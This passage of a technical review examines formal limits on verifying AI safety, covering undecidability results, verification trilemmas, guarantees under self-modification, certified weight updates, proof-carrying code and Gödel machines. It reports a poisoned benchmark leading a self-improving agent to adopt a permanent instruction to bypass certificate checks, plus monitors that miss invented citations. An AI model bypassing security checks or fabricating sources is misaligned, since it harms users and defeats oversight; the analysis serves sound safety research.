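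*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly concludes from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This is too broad, since some questions about the extended traffic controller are undecidable but whether both lights can be green is decidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful. It grants that computational limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and concludes only that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use.

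Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a designer who fixes a mathematical theory in advance and proves safety within it faces a dilemma. First-order logic has a complete set of proof rules, so every statement that follows from the axioms has a proof. But no first-order axioms describe the whole numbers uniquely, because any axioms true of the whole numbers are also true of "non-standard" systems with additional, infinitely large numbers. Second-order logic can describe the whole numbers uniquely, because it can also refer to all sets of numbers, but it has no complete set of proof rules.

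He rejects the first-order option because he mistakenly believes it cannot contain Peano arithmetic. The real limitation is that, by Gödel's theorem, some safe programs have no safety proof. The non-standard numbers do not invalidate the proofs that exist, because whatever follows from the axioms is true of every system that satisfies them, including the ordinary whole numbers. A designer can therefore still use the theory if it can prove the chosen design safe.

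### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Real computers are finite, and this seems to remove the problem. Gumbau Mezquita's answer is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

The theorem is about *finite structures*, which are finite collections of objects together with tables listing which objects stand in which relations. A first-order sentence is *finitely valid* if it is true in every finite structure. For example, "if the objects are arranged in a line, one of them comes last" is false of the whole numbers but true of any finite collection with at least one object. Trakhtenbrot proved that if the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects, no algorithm can decide which sentences are finitely valid, or even list them all. This is surprising because an algorithm can list the sentences that are true in all structures, including infinite ones, by working through every possible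 proof.

The proof describes the run of a machine M as a set of tables. The objects serve both as moments in time and as positions in memory. One relation orders them, and others record the machine's state at each moment, the cell it is reading and the symbol in each cell. A sentence φ_M then combines four conditions:

1. The objects form a line with a beginning and no loops.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting state, with the input in memory.
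3. Each moment follows from the previous one by M's rules, and cells that M is not using keep their contents.
4. At some moment, M is in its stopping state.

If M stops, its run fits into a large enough finite set of tables, so φ_M is true in some finite structure. If M never stops, it has no completed run to put in the tables, so φ_M is false in every finite structure and "not φ_M" is finitely valid. If an algorithm could list all finitely valid sentences, one could run M while watching the list for "not φ_M". Either M would stop or the sentence would appear, which would solve the halting problem.

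Suppose the controller at the crossing simulates M, turns both lights green if M stops, and keeps both lights red if it runs out of memory. For a computer with a given amount of memory, we can determine whether the controller is safe by checking every state. But it is safe on computers of every size only if M never stops. The halting problem therefore remains even if we consider only finite computers, because there is no limit on the size of the computer, just as there was none on the length of the run.

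But a deployed system runs on one computer. A guarantee for a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory does not depend on what the same program would do with 10^100 bytes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle certify any one finite configuration, but he demands a guarantee for all of them, arguing that self-modification might produce any configuration next. That reason does not apply to systems that do not change. Even a self-modifying system may be unable to reach some finite configurations, and a proof would have to cover only those it can reach.

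Some programs have a guarantee that holds on every size of computer. The turn-taking controller is one example, because its invariant proof works for a counter of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether such a guarantee holds, but a designer may still be able to determine this for their own program.

### How hard one finite case can be

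For a single finite configuration, Gumbau Mezquita uses *descriptive complexity*, which relates the logical language needed to state a property to the resources needed to check it. Some properties can only be stated in a language that can repeat a step. To define the reachable states of a program, for example, one starts with the initial state, adds every state one step away, and repeats until nothing new appears. *Least fixed-point logic* allows this kind of repetition, in which steps only add items. On finite structures whose objects are ordered, it expresses exactly the properties that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Partial fixed-point logic* also allows a repeated step to remove items, so the process can go through exponentially many stages, and the logic expresses exactly the properties in PSPACE.

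Gumbau Mezquita asserts without proof that safety specifications for a self-improving system require partial fixed-point logic. But the crossing's safety can be specified in the weaker language, since the question is whether a state with two green lights is reachable. The number of possible states is a better reason to expect difficulty. Checking reachability takes polynomial time in the number of states, but a program with m bits of memory can have 2^m states. The problem is PSPACE-complete when measured by the length of the program and the size of its memory.

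He also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure that runs in less than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. It leaves open a procedure that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301. Ruling out every procedure faster than exponential time requires a stronger unproved assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis.

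PSPACE-hardness is also a worst case over a whole class, so the safety proof for one program on one computer may still be short.

### The trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita combines these results into a *trilemma*, in which a verifier must give up soundness, completeness or tractability. A verifier with all three would answer every case correctly in polynomial time. For single finite configurations, this would contradict PSPACE-hardness unless P = PSPACE. For all finite configurations at once, it would contradict Trakhtenbrot's theorem whether or not P = PSPACE.

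Giving up completeness does the least harm. A conservative verifier rejects some safe systems, but those rejections don't matter to a developer if the verifier accepts the system the developer wants to use. Under the trilemma, such a verifier can be both sound and fast.

Agarwal had already published a similar trilemma in two versions. The first appeared in March 2026 in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*. Its three properties were soundness, tractability and "generality", which combined completeness with coverage of an unbounded range of inputs. It relied on three barriers: the computational difficulty of verification, the impossibility of inferring a system's internal goals from its behaviour, and the limits of finite evidence.

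The barrier about internal goals and the computational barrier require incompatible notions of alignment. The barrier about internal goals assumes that two networks can compute the same function but differ in alignment because their internal representations differ. The computational barrier uses Rice's theorem, which requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes. The May version, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, replaces generality with completeness and relies on only two barriers. The "semantic" barrier is that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time, and the "statistical" barrier is that no sound and tractable verifier is complete. These are logically equivalent, since both mean that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable, so either barrier would be enough if its assumptions held.

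### What finite observation can settle

The statistical barrier applies to a verifier that can examine a system only by trying inputs. Suppose it tries n inputs on a safe system. Another system could give the same n outputs and behave dangerously on some other input. The verifier has the same evidence about both, so it must either certify the dangerous system, which makes it unsound, or reject the safe one, which makes it incomplete.

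Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that changes its answer at an unknown threshold. Trying n inputs divides the range into n + 1 gaps, one of which must cover at least 1/(n + 1) of the range. The trials do not show where in that gap the threshold lies, so any sound, deterministic verifier of this kind has a worst-case miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.5% for 99 trials.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor reading only a system's internal record cannot distinguish a real bibliography entry from an invented one if both look complete. Adding more monitors that read the same text does not help, because checking whether the entry is real requires searching the literature.

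A verifier that only tries inputs may miss information in the program's code. Agarwal's March version argues that a verifier is restricted to finitely many trials because it must run in polynomial time, and Gumbau Mezquita likewise holds that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour. Neither inference is valid, because a verifier can also reason about code, as in the invariant proof for the crossing. The barrier does constrain an outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs, but a developer has the code and the weights.

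Agarwal's May version also includes an experiment on a small network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Agarwal applied interval bound propagation, a fast method that calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores how the units depend on one another. Of the ten nested squares Agarwal tried, the largest that the method certified covered 49% of the region. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

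This mainly shows the weakness of one method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Thirty-two units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a computer could determine exactly whether the network meets the specification by checking the corners of every piece. The network also got only 95% of test points right, so it may violate the specification somewhere in the square. If it does, refusing to certify the whole region would be correct.

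### Yao's threshold

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification becomes intractable once a system is expressive enough, even if its memory is limited. Yao calls a type of system expressive to degree m if it can realize every yes-or-no function on any m inputs. The main verification theorem is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check a "no" answer given suitable evidence, which here is one harmful input.

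The proof turns a logical formula into a system that reads truth values for the formula's variables and acts safely only if they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all possible values, and deciding this is a standard coNP-complete problem. Verification is hard because m variables have 2^m combinations of values, each a separate input. Expressiveness on m inputs, as Yao defines it, would not be enough to show this hardness, because one could test all m. The result also does not separate general systems from narrow ones, since the ReLU networks of the previous section are just as hard to verify when they have a single narrow task.

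Yao extends the theorem to systems that may fail on a small fraction ε of inputs, provided that ε is below a threshold of about $2^{-\Omega(m)}$. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion from high-impact AI, and says that this tolerance lies within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold falls exponentially as m grows, so a fixed tolerance of 10^-9 ends up above it once a system is complex enough. If the threshold is exactly 2^-m, this happens from m = 30. Above the threshold, the theorem no longer applies and sampling becomes an option. About three billion random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion, whatever the value of m. This is a statistical bound, not a proof, and it holds only if inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs.

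Yao also defends the reliance on worst cases. Programmers accept sorting methods that are slow in the worst case because such cases are rare, but a capable AI with the wrong goals would look for the situations in which safety measures fail. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee for the worst *input*. The complexity theorems, however, are about the worst *system*, the one that is hardest to verify, and developers can choose an easier one. If they have to verify a program whose author wants to hide a fault, they may well face the worst system, and a sound verifier will then return "don't know".

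### A limit on systems that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use similar mathematics to reach a different conclusion. They prove that no system can be *safe*, *trusted* and an *AGI* at once. By their definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has a non-zero chance of solving any given problem instance that a human can provably solve.

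The proof uses the same construction as Pérez-Acle's safe but uncertified controller. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and let G be a program that loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise stops at once. A is safe, so it never gives this answer, and G therefore stops. Panigrahy and Sharan add the role of trust. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops. A cannot give that answer, so by the definition it is not an AGI.

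This version assumes that A is deterministic and always returns an answer. For the general case, Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that takes a record of a finished run of A as input. Checking a record takes finite time even if A might run forever. They also extend the result to planning, to finding routes through graphs, and to systems that output probabilities instead of definite answers.

The theorem assumes that people already accept A as safe, possibly because of a proof, and establishes a limit on what A can answer. It does not show that people cannot certify a general system. "Safe" also has an unusual meaning here. It means that a system never says anything false, so a safe system could still cause harm.

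The definition of AGI is also very demanding, since failing on one program written about the system itself disqualifies a system that outperforms people at everything else. A person would fail the corresponding test, because someone who only makes true statements can't say that a program stops if the program is written to loop whenever that person says so. If people told a second AI that A is safe, it could certify G immediately. The proof also doesn't depend on A being general, as it works equally well for a simple verifier that checks traffic controllers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that practical systems may rely on looser ones.

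### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and argue that developers should therefore not start with an arbitrary AI. They published the argument as a preprint in 2024 and then in a journal under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). They assume throughout that they have access to a "judge", a program that correctly determines whether any given output is acceptable for its input.

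Their first proposal is to build systems from proven parts. Developers begin with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every system they assemble this way has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network always halts, and so does any finite stack of layers.

Halting is unusually easy to preserve, however. Suppose one program switches only the main light between red and green, and another does the same with the side light. Each on its own satisfies the specification that at most one light is green, but running them together can turn both lights green. Developers who combine such programs need a proof that the combination preserves safety, just as a proof by invariant must show that every step preserves the invariant.

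Melo and colleagues' second proposal is to force every system to halt. Operators of language models already limit the number of tokens, because a model might otherwise never produce the token that marks the end of the text. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly needs a limit on its own loop as well. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter, or a parameter inside the model that moves it into a final state after a certain number of steps. The model could have several final states and even cycle among them, as long as there are few enough, perhaps 2^5, for human specialists to examine each one. They also suggest a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward the system could obtain.

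If the input also has a fixed length, one can in principle test every input with the judge, though Melo and colleagues concede that this is intractable in general. Their practical limit of 2^80 cases allows inputs of only 80 bits, or ten ordinary characters of text. A million processors each checking a billion inputs per second would need about 38 years to check them all. For some networks, Melo and colleagues propose checking the regions on which the network is linear instead of every input.

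Gumbau Mezquita's first reply is that a halting requirement makes safety decidable only for individual finite systems, while safety across all finite configurations remains undecidable by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. But Melo and colleagues propose to design and certify one particular system with a fixed input size and a fixed number of steps, so they do not need a guarantee for all configurations. The reply would matter if the system could later change its own limits.

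Gumbau Mezquita also replies that even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard to check. This is a fair objection to exhaustive testing, though Melo and colleagues had already conceded that this testing is intractable. It does not affect their proposal to build systems from proven parts, because developers would produce the proof together with the system and nobody would have to search through its states. He does not address that proposal in his reply, although it is the stronger of the two.

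Melo and colleagues are therefore right that the undecidability theorems allow provably safe systems to exist. But they give no evidence that any of these systems has broad abilities, and they describe their article as a restatement of established theorems without an empirical contribution. The set of provably safe systems is infinite, but this is little reason to think it includes a general one, since there are also infinitely many safe traffic controllers that differ only in how long they keep each light green.

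## Whether a guarantee survives self-modification

A proof about one program does not cover the program that later replaces it. For example, the running-time limits that Melo and colleagues recommend protect people only as long as the system cannot raise them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can extend a safety certificate across such changes, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting one. For many kinds of change no such algorithm exists, although his theorem does not show this. But some systems that never stop changing can still have a lasting guarantee.

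### Kinds of self-modification

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, weights, memory or tools that alters its later behaviour. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as an agent's changes to the components that govern its own learning and decision-making.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, sort changes by what they affect. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It could respond in several ways:

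- It could add a permanent instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. This changes how it does its tasks, but not its weights or the way it learns.
- It could change the rule that selects its training examples, so that it trains on more corrected cases of missed tests. This changes how later versions learn.
- It could change the procedure that revises such rules. The old procedure might adjust a rule directly according to the number of failures, and the new one might search through several candidate rules.

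Pu and co-authors reserve the term *recursive self-improvement* for systems that make the last kind of change and use the new procedure in later rounds. A reminder that applies only to the current patch is not a lasting change.

Proving that future changes are safe requires knowing which changes can occur. Editing the prompt does not alter which changes are possible, because the same procedure will choose the next edit. Replacing that procedure may allow new kinds of edit, which a proof about the old procedure does not cover.

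### How systems change in 2026

Many current systems carry changes from one task to the next without necessarily altering their update procedures, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Agents save memories, reusable skills, tools and workflows, and some methods also retrain a model's weights on material the model helped produce.

Pu and colleagues describe Hyperagents, a research system in which one agent modifies both a second agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. They also report an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno tampered with the benchmark that guides these improvements by adding tasks that used self-signed certificates, which fail the check of a web server's identity. The improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to bypass the check. Later versions inherited the instruction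 and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

This is a single experiment on a research system, but it shows that a change can remove a safety property and that later changes may not restore it. Both surveys draw mainly on research literature, so they are weaker evidence about commercial products.

### Fixed or changing, narrow or general

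Whether a system changes itself is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The table below gives an example of each combination, using "narrow" and "general" in their everyday senses. The adaptive narrow example comes from *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), in which agents learned to avoid hazards in small grid worlds and then kept learning in changed versions of those worlds.

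| | Stays fixed | Changes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Turn-taking traffic controller | Grid-world agent of Anisimov and colleagues |
| General | Language model with frozen weights and no memory of earlier conversations | Coding agent that rewrites its tools and its improvement procedure, as in Hyperagents |

Gumbau Mezquita's claim about lasting guarantees concerns whether a system's behaviour keeps changing. By his stasis definition, a frozen language model is narrow, however many subjects it can discuss, while the grid-world agent is not narrow as long as learning keeps changing its behaviour. A reader who takes "only narrow AI can be certified safe forever" as a claim about the range of tasks a system can handle will misjudge both systems.

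### The theorem on persistence

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a *transition operator* Φ. Every program has a code number, and Φ takes the number x of a program and returns the number Φ(x) of the program that replaces it. Φ must be computable and must always return an answer. Applying it repeatedly produces the *evolution trace*

$$x_0,\quad x_1=\Phi(x_0),\quad x_2=\Phi(x_1),\quad \ldots$$

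A trace reaches *semantic stasis* if, from some point on, every program in it computes the same function. The code may still change, for instance if the system keeps rewriting it to run faster.

Let P be the set of functions that count as safe. Call a program *silent* if it never returns an output on any input. His Theorem 7 has three hypotheses:

1. The silent program is unsafe, and at least one program is safe.
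2. Φ is *semantically well-defined*: if two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function.
3. Φ is *disruptive*: the successor of the silent program is unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these hypotheses, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

$$\mathrm{PRESERVE}=\{x : x\text{ is safe}\iff\Phi(x)\text{ is safe}\}.$$

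The proof applies Rice's theorem to membership in PRESERVE. Because Φ is semantically well-defined, whether x belongs to PRESERVE depends only on the function that x computes, so membership is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because the silent program belongs to the set, being unsafe both before and after the change, while the safe program with an unsafe successor does not. Membership is therefore undecidable.

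This proof is correct. Gumbau Mezquita describes his result as Rice's theorem applied to the preservation of safety rather than to safety itself.

### What the hypotheses leave out

The theorem requires that the silent program, which never outputs anything, be unsafe. This excludes many ordinary safety properties, because most of them are prohibitions, such as "never reveal the password", and the silent program obeys every prohibition of this kind. The theorem applies to properties that require some output, such as "answer every question".

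Ordinary training, which uses gradient descent, violates the second hypothesis. A network with a single ReLU unit multiplies its input by a weight w, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight v. It computes the same function with w = 1 and v = 1 as with w = 2 and v = 0.5. Each version can be trained for one step to bring its output on input 1 closer to 0, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared output as the error. The first version's output falls from 1 to 0.81 and the second's from 1 to 0.585, so the two no longer compute the same function. The theorem therefore does not cover systems that learn by gradient descent, although next-step safety may still be undecidable for them for other reasons.

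### A change that always destroys safety

Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from the theorem in his Corollary 4. The *prediction claim* is that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next change. The *stasis claim* is that only a system that eventually reaches stasis can have a persistent guarantee. The three tests of these claims below do not come from published work, but each is short enough to check by hand.

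The first uses his own example of a P and a Φ that satisfy the hypotheses. A program counts as safe if it is *total*, meaning it returns an output for every input. Φ replaces a program x with one that gives the same output as x on input 0 and runs forever on every other input.

No successor is total, so every safe program becomes unsafe at the next step. An algorithm that always answers "no" therefore correctly predicts whether Φ(x) will be safe when x is safe. This contradicts the prediction claim, which is that no such algorithm exists.

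The theorem still holds in this example, but for a reason unrelated to change. Every successor is unsafe, so PRESERVE contains exactly the programs that are already unsafe. Deciding whether x belongs to PRESERVE therefore means deciding whether x is safe now, which the prediction claim takes as known. The corollary's proof wrongly assumes that an algorithm that works for safe programs would also decide membership of PRESERVE. Deciding membership requires correct answers about unsafe programs too.

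### An example in which prediction is impossible

A different choice of P and Φ does support the prediction claim. Let a program be safe if it never outputs 1 on input 0. Let Φ(x) be the program that ignores its own input, runs x on input 1, and outputs 1 if that run stops.

For any program M and input w, we can write a program x that returns 0 on input 0 and runs M on w on any other input. The program x is obviously safe from its code. Its successor runs x on input 1, and therefore runs M on w, then outputs 1 if M stops. The successor is therefore unsafe exactly when M stops on w. An algorithm that could predict safety after the next change, even only for programs with a proof of current safety, would solve the halting problem.

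Theorem 7 does not cover this example, because it applies only when the silent program is unsafe, and here the silent program counts as safe because it never outputs 1. The reasoning nevertheless extends to many other prohibitions. Suppose that the silent program is safe and has a safe successor, that some safe program g has an unsafe successor, and that Φ is semantically well-defined. Then the program B from the proof of Rice's theorem, which runs M on w and then behaves like g, is safe whether or not M stops, but its successor is safe only if M never stops. The prediction claim is therefore true under these conditions.

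The prediction claim can also be true when the theorem's hypotheses hold. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) reverse the property above and count a program as good if it outputs 1 on input 0. The silent program is then bad, and the same Φ satisfies all three hypotheses. A program that outputs 1 on input 0 and runs M on w for any other input is good now, and its successor is good exactly when M halts on w.

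If systems can install any program as their successor, no algorithm can always predict whether the successor will be safe. For any program s, one can write a harmless program that stores the text of s and replaces itself with s at the next step. An algorithm that could predict whether the successor of every such harmless program is safe could also decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

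Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure that always stops can approve exactly those updates that turn a bad program into a good one. They describe this as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and stress that such worst-case results do not rule out self-improvement or useful checks in restricted settings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that these constraints limit recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out.

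One such restriction is a time limit. If safety covers only the first T steps on input 0, running the system for T steps shows whether it is safe, but the guarantee no longer rules out an output of 1 at step T + 1.

### Systems that never settle and stay safe

The stasis claim involves the same mistake, since a guarantee can be possible for a particular system even though no algorithm works for all systems. Suppose a traffic controller replaces its program every Friday night with a weekend version that has longer green phases for the main road, and restores the weekday version every Sunday night. The controller never reaches stasis, because its behaviour keeps changing. But both versions preserve the invariant that at most one light is green, and swapping them does not change the lights. Two short proofs, one for each version, therefore cover the controller for as long as it runs.

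A system's behaviour can also keep changing indefinitely. Suppose another controller numbers all possible traffic situations 0, 1, 2 and so on, and looks up the current one in a table. The table starts empty, and the controller sets both lights red for any situation not yet in it. Every night it adds a row for the next situation, with one of two approved settings, either main green and side red or main red and side green. With unlimited memory, the controller's behaviour changes every night forever.

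The table starts empty, so it contains no unsafe setting. If it contains no unsafe setting one day, it contains none the next, because the new row holds an approved setting. By induction, no version of the controller ever turns both lights green. The proof holds even if the system chooses between the two settings with a learning method that nobody understands, as long as that method can only pick one of the two.

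It might seem that this works only because the table's Φ is not disruptive. But the stasis claim fails under the theorem's own hypotheses too. Let a program be safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and define Φ as follows:

- On input 0, the successor gives the same answer as the current program if the current program answers 0 on input 1. If the current program gives any other answer on input 1, the successor answers 0 on input 0.
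- On input 2, the successor's answer is one higher than the current program's.
- On all other inputs, the two programs give the same answers.

All three hypotheses hold here. A program that answers 1 on input 0 and 5 on input 1 is safe but has an unsafe successor, the silent program has a silent successor, and the successor's function depends only on the current program's function. Suppose the starting program answers 1, 0 and 0 on inputs 0, 1 and 2. Its successors answer 1, 0 and 1, then 1, 0 and 2, and so on. The trace never reaches stasis because the answer on input 2 keeps growing, but by induction the answer on input 0 is always 1.

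Proof by induction can extend a safety guarantee to every future version of a system by showing that the first version satisfies an invariant and that every permitted change preserves it. Separate certificates for each version can't do this, because proofs about the first hundred versions do not cover the next one. Gumbau Mezquita's objection that a chain of certificates "never composes into a single certificate of persistence" is therefore true of separate certificates but does not apply to induction.

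He partly concedes this in his discussion of engineering. He writes that Theorem 7 may not apply if designers restrict Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but that the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on what it needs to change. The extended traffic controller from the previous section simulates arbitrary programs without connecting them to the lights. It could let those programs rewrite themselves without limit, and the proof about the lights would still hold.

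Stasis is also a poor test in practice, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will reach it. If the controller with the table adds rows only until some program M stops, it reaches stasis if and only if M stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

### Weights that change inside a certified region

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives neural networks a guarantee of this kind. The method starts from a trained network and puts an interval around each weight's current value. It then applies interval bound propagation, which Agarwal's experiment also used, to ranges of weights instead of ranges of inputs. For example, if an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Carrying such ranges through all the layers gives a worst-case score that holds for every network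 whose weights lie within the intervals.

An optimisation method widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst-case score still meets the requirement. After that, any training method can propose new weights using any data, and a short routine moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest endpoint. Every later version of the network therefore lies in the certified region, so the guarantee covers them all in advance.

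The experiments, which included image recognition and hate speech detection, required a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task. Nobody can test every possible input, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the average from a sample and add a safety margin. With 10,000 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The calculated ranges also become looser as networks grow deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have intervals so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen, which limits further learning.

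Anisimov and colleagues avoid sampling error because their grid worlds have few enough states to list. They require a label for every action that could lead straight into danger. A computer then lists every state with such an action and finds intervals for the agent's weights. While the weights stay inside these intervals, the agent's top-ranked action is safe in all of the listed states. Training on a changed task keeps the weights inside them. A common alternative only penalises changes to important weights, and agents trained that way could lose their safe behaviour.

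This guarantee covers the original task but not hazards that appear only in the new one. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the agent always takes its top-ranked action. The agents are narrow in the everyday sense and their worlds are tiny, but they are still a counterexample to the stasis claim, because their behaviour can keep changing while their safety on the original task remains guaranteed.

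Both methods depend on a routine that the learning system cannot alter. If an agent could edit the intervals, or the code that enforces them, the proof would no longer apply.

### One fixed program with a changing memory

The weights in these examples change, but the program that updates and limits them does not. Any self-modifying system can in fact be described as a fixed program that stores its current version as data:

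```
start:  x = the first version
repeat forever:
    read an input, run program x on it, output the result
    x = Φ(x)
```

The text of this loop never changes, and self-modification is an ordinary change to the variable x. Computers already work this way. Software that rewrites itself changes the contents of memory but leaves the processor's circuits as they are.

The translation also works in reverse. The turn-taking controller uses a variable to record which road goes next. One could replace the variable with two programs, one that turns the main light green and one that turns the side light green, each of which replaces itself with the other when it finishes. The lights would behave exactly as before, but the controller would now be self-modifying, rewriting itself at every turn and never reaching stasis.

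Whether a system is in stasis therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. Gumbau Mezquita writes that "the system" is the whole sequence of programs together with Φ. That whole never changes, so his question about persistence is about the safety of one fixed program, the loop above with a given first version and a given Φ. Like any other fixed program, the loop may have a safety proof.

Gong and colleagues also describe an evolving system by its state, which includes its memory, skills, tools, workflows and weights. They add that any updating or evaluation procedures the system changes must also count as part of the changing configuration. In the loop, this means that x stores the update procedure and Φ runs it.

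Where we draw a system's boundary changes what a proof has to cover, though not how safe the system is. Consider a language model with frozen weights that reads and writes a file of notes. If the system is only the model, it is fixed and the notes are part of its input. A guarantee for all inputs then has to hold for every possible file, including one written by an attacker. If the system includes the notes, it modifies itself, but a proof can use facts about which notes the model can write. Suppose some notes would cause harm, but the model can never write them and nobody else has access to the file. Then a proof is possible only if the system includes the notes.

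Real systems also learn from new experience, which Φ(x) leaves out. In Gumbau Mezquita's framework, the first program and Φ determine every later version. For a system that learns from users or sensors, the next version is Φ(x, e), where e is what the system has just experienced. Φ must then preserve an invariant for every e that could occur. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition likewise requires an update method to be safe for every possible set of new training data.

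Self-modification therefore makes a proof harder mainly by enlarging the set of states that the invariant has to cover. If x can become any program and nothing restricts how its outputs are used, the only properties certain to last are those that all programs share, and none of those is a useful safety property. Designers can limit what x can become, either by fixing a set of permitted changes or by adding a gate that checks each proposed change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that a fallible gate's error rate must shrink over time for the total risk to stay bounded. If the gate is itself a self-modifying AI, the question of whether guarantees last applies to it too. Designers can also limit what x can affect, by giving control of the lights to code that x cannot rewrite.

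## Self-modification under proof

Designers do not have to list the permitted changes in advance if a gate checks each change. If the gate installs a new version only when someone has proved that it preserves the invariant, every later version is safe by induction, regardless of who or what proposed the change. Such designs differ in who finds the proof, which theory the proof uses, and whether the system may also replace the gate.

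### Updates that carry their own proof

George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997 so that people could safely run programs from suppliers they did not trust. For an update to the traffic controller, it would work like this:

1. The city publishes the specification, that at most one light is green, and axioms describing what each instruction does to the lights.
2. A supplier writes a new controller and finds an invariant for it.
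3. The supplier sends the code together with a safety proof based on that invariant.
4. A small checking program reads the code, works out what the proof must establish, and tests whether each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. If every line does, it installs the controller.

The proof has to start from the state in which the old controller leaves the lights. A new program that is safe when both lights start red may be unsafe if the main light is green when it takes over.

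The code and its proof could come from a stranger or an AI system, because the guarantee depends only on the checker, the axioms and the specification. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof still holds for the altered code, in which case that code is safe too. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is much easier because the checker only has to follow the steps.

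A gate like this is sound but incomplete. Moser and colleagues show that if it accepts only proven improvements, it rejects infinitely many real ones. Proving that an update improves on a bad program requires proving that the old program is bad, which in their model means that it never outputs 1 on input 0. This is a "for all" statement, and no theory with checkable proofs can prove every true statement of that form. A gate that requires only a proof of safety needs no proof about the old program, but some safe programs can't be proven safe either.

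### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, combined the supplier and the checker in one program that rewrites itself. The program starts with an ordinary learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then works as follows:

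1. The searcher runs many proof-generating programs. Each can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and build up a proof about it. It can extend the proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append an axiom" or "apply an inference rule to two earlier lines", so no invalid step can get in.
2. A routine called check() compares the latest line of the proof with a *target theorem*, which has the form

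$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

3. If the line matches and there is still time before t₁, the machine hands control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite all of the software, including the proof searcher and check().

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better replacement later. A proof of the target theorem therefore also shows that waiting has lower expected utility than switching now, which is why Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal.

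His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true. Suppose one axiom states that a lamp turns red within one second, when it takes three. This contradicts none of the other axioms, yet the machine could use it to prove that a shorter all-red phase is better, and adopt a change that causes crashes. The theorem also concerns utility, not safety. If the reward is the number of cars per hour, the proofs have no bearing on safety unless the designers add a collision penalty to the reward or a safety requirement to the target theorem.

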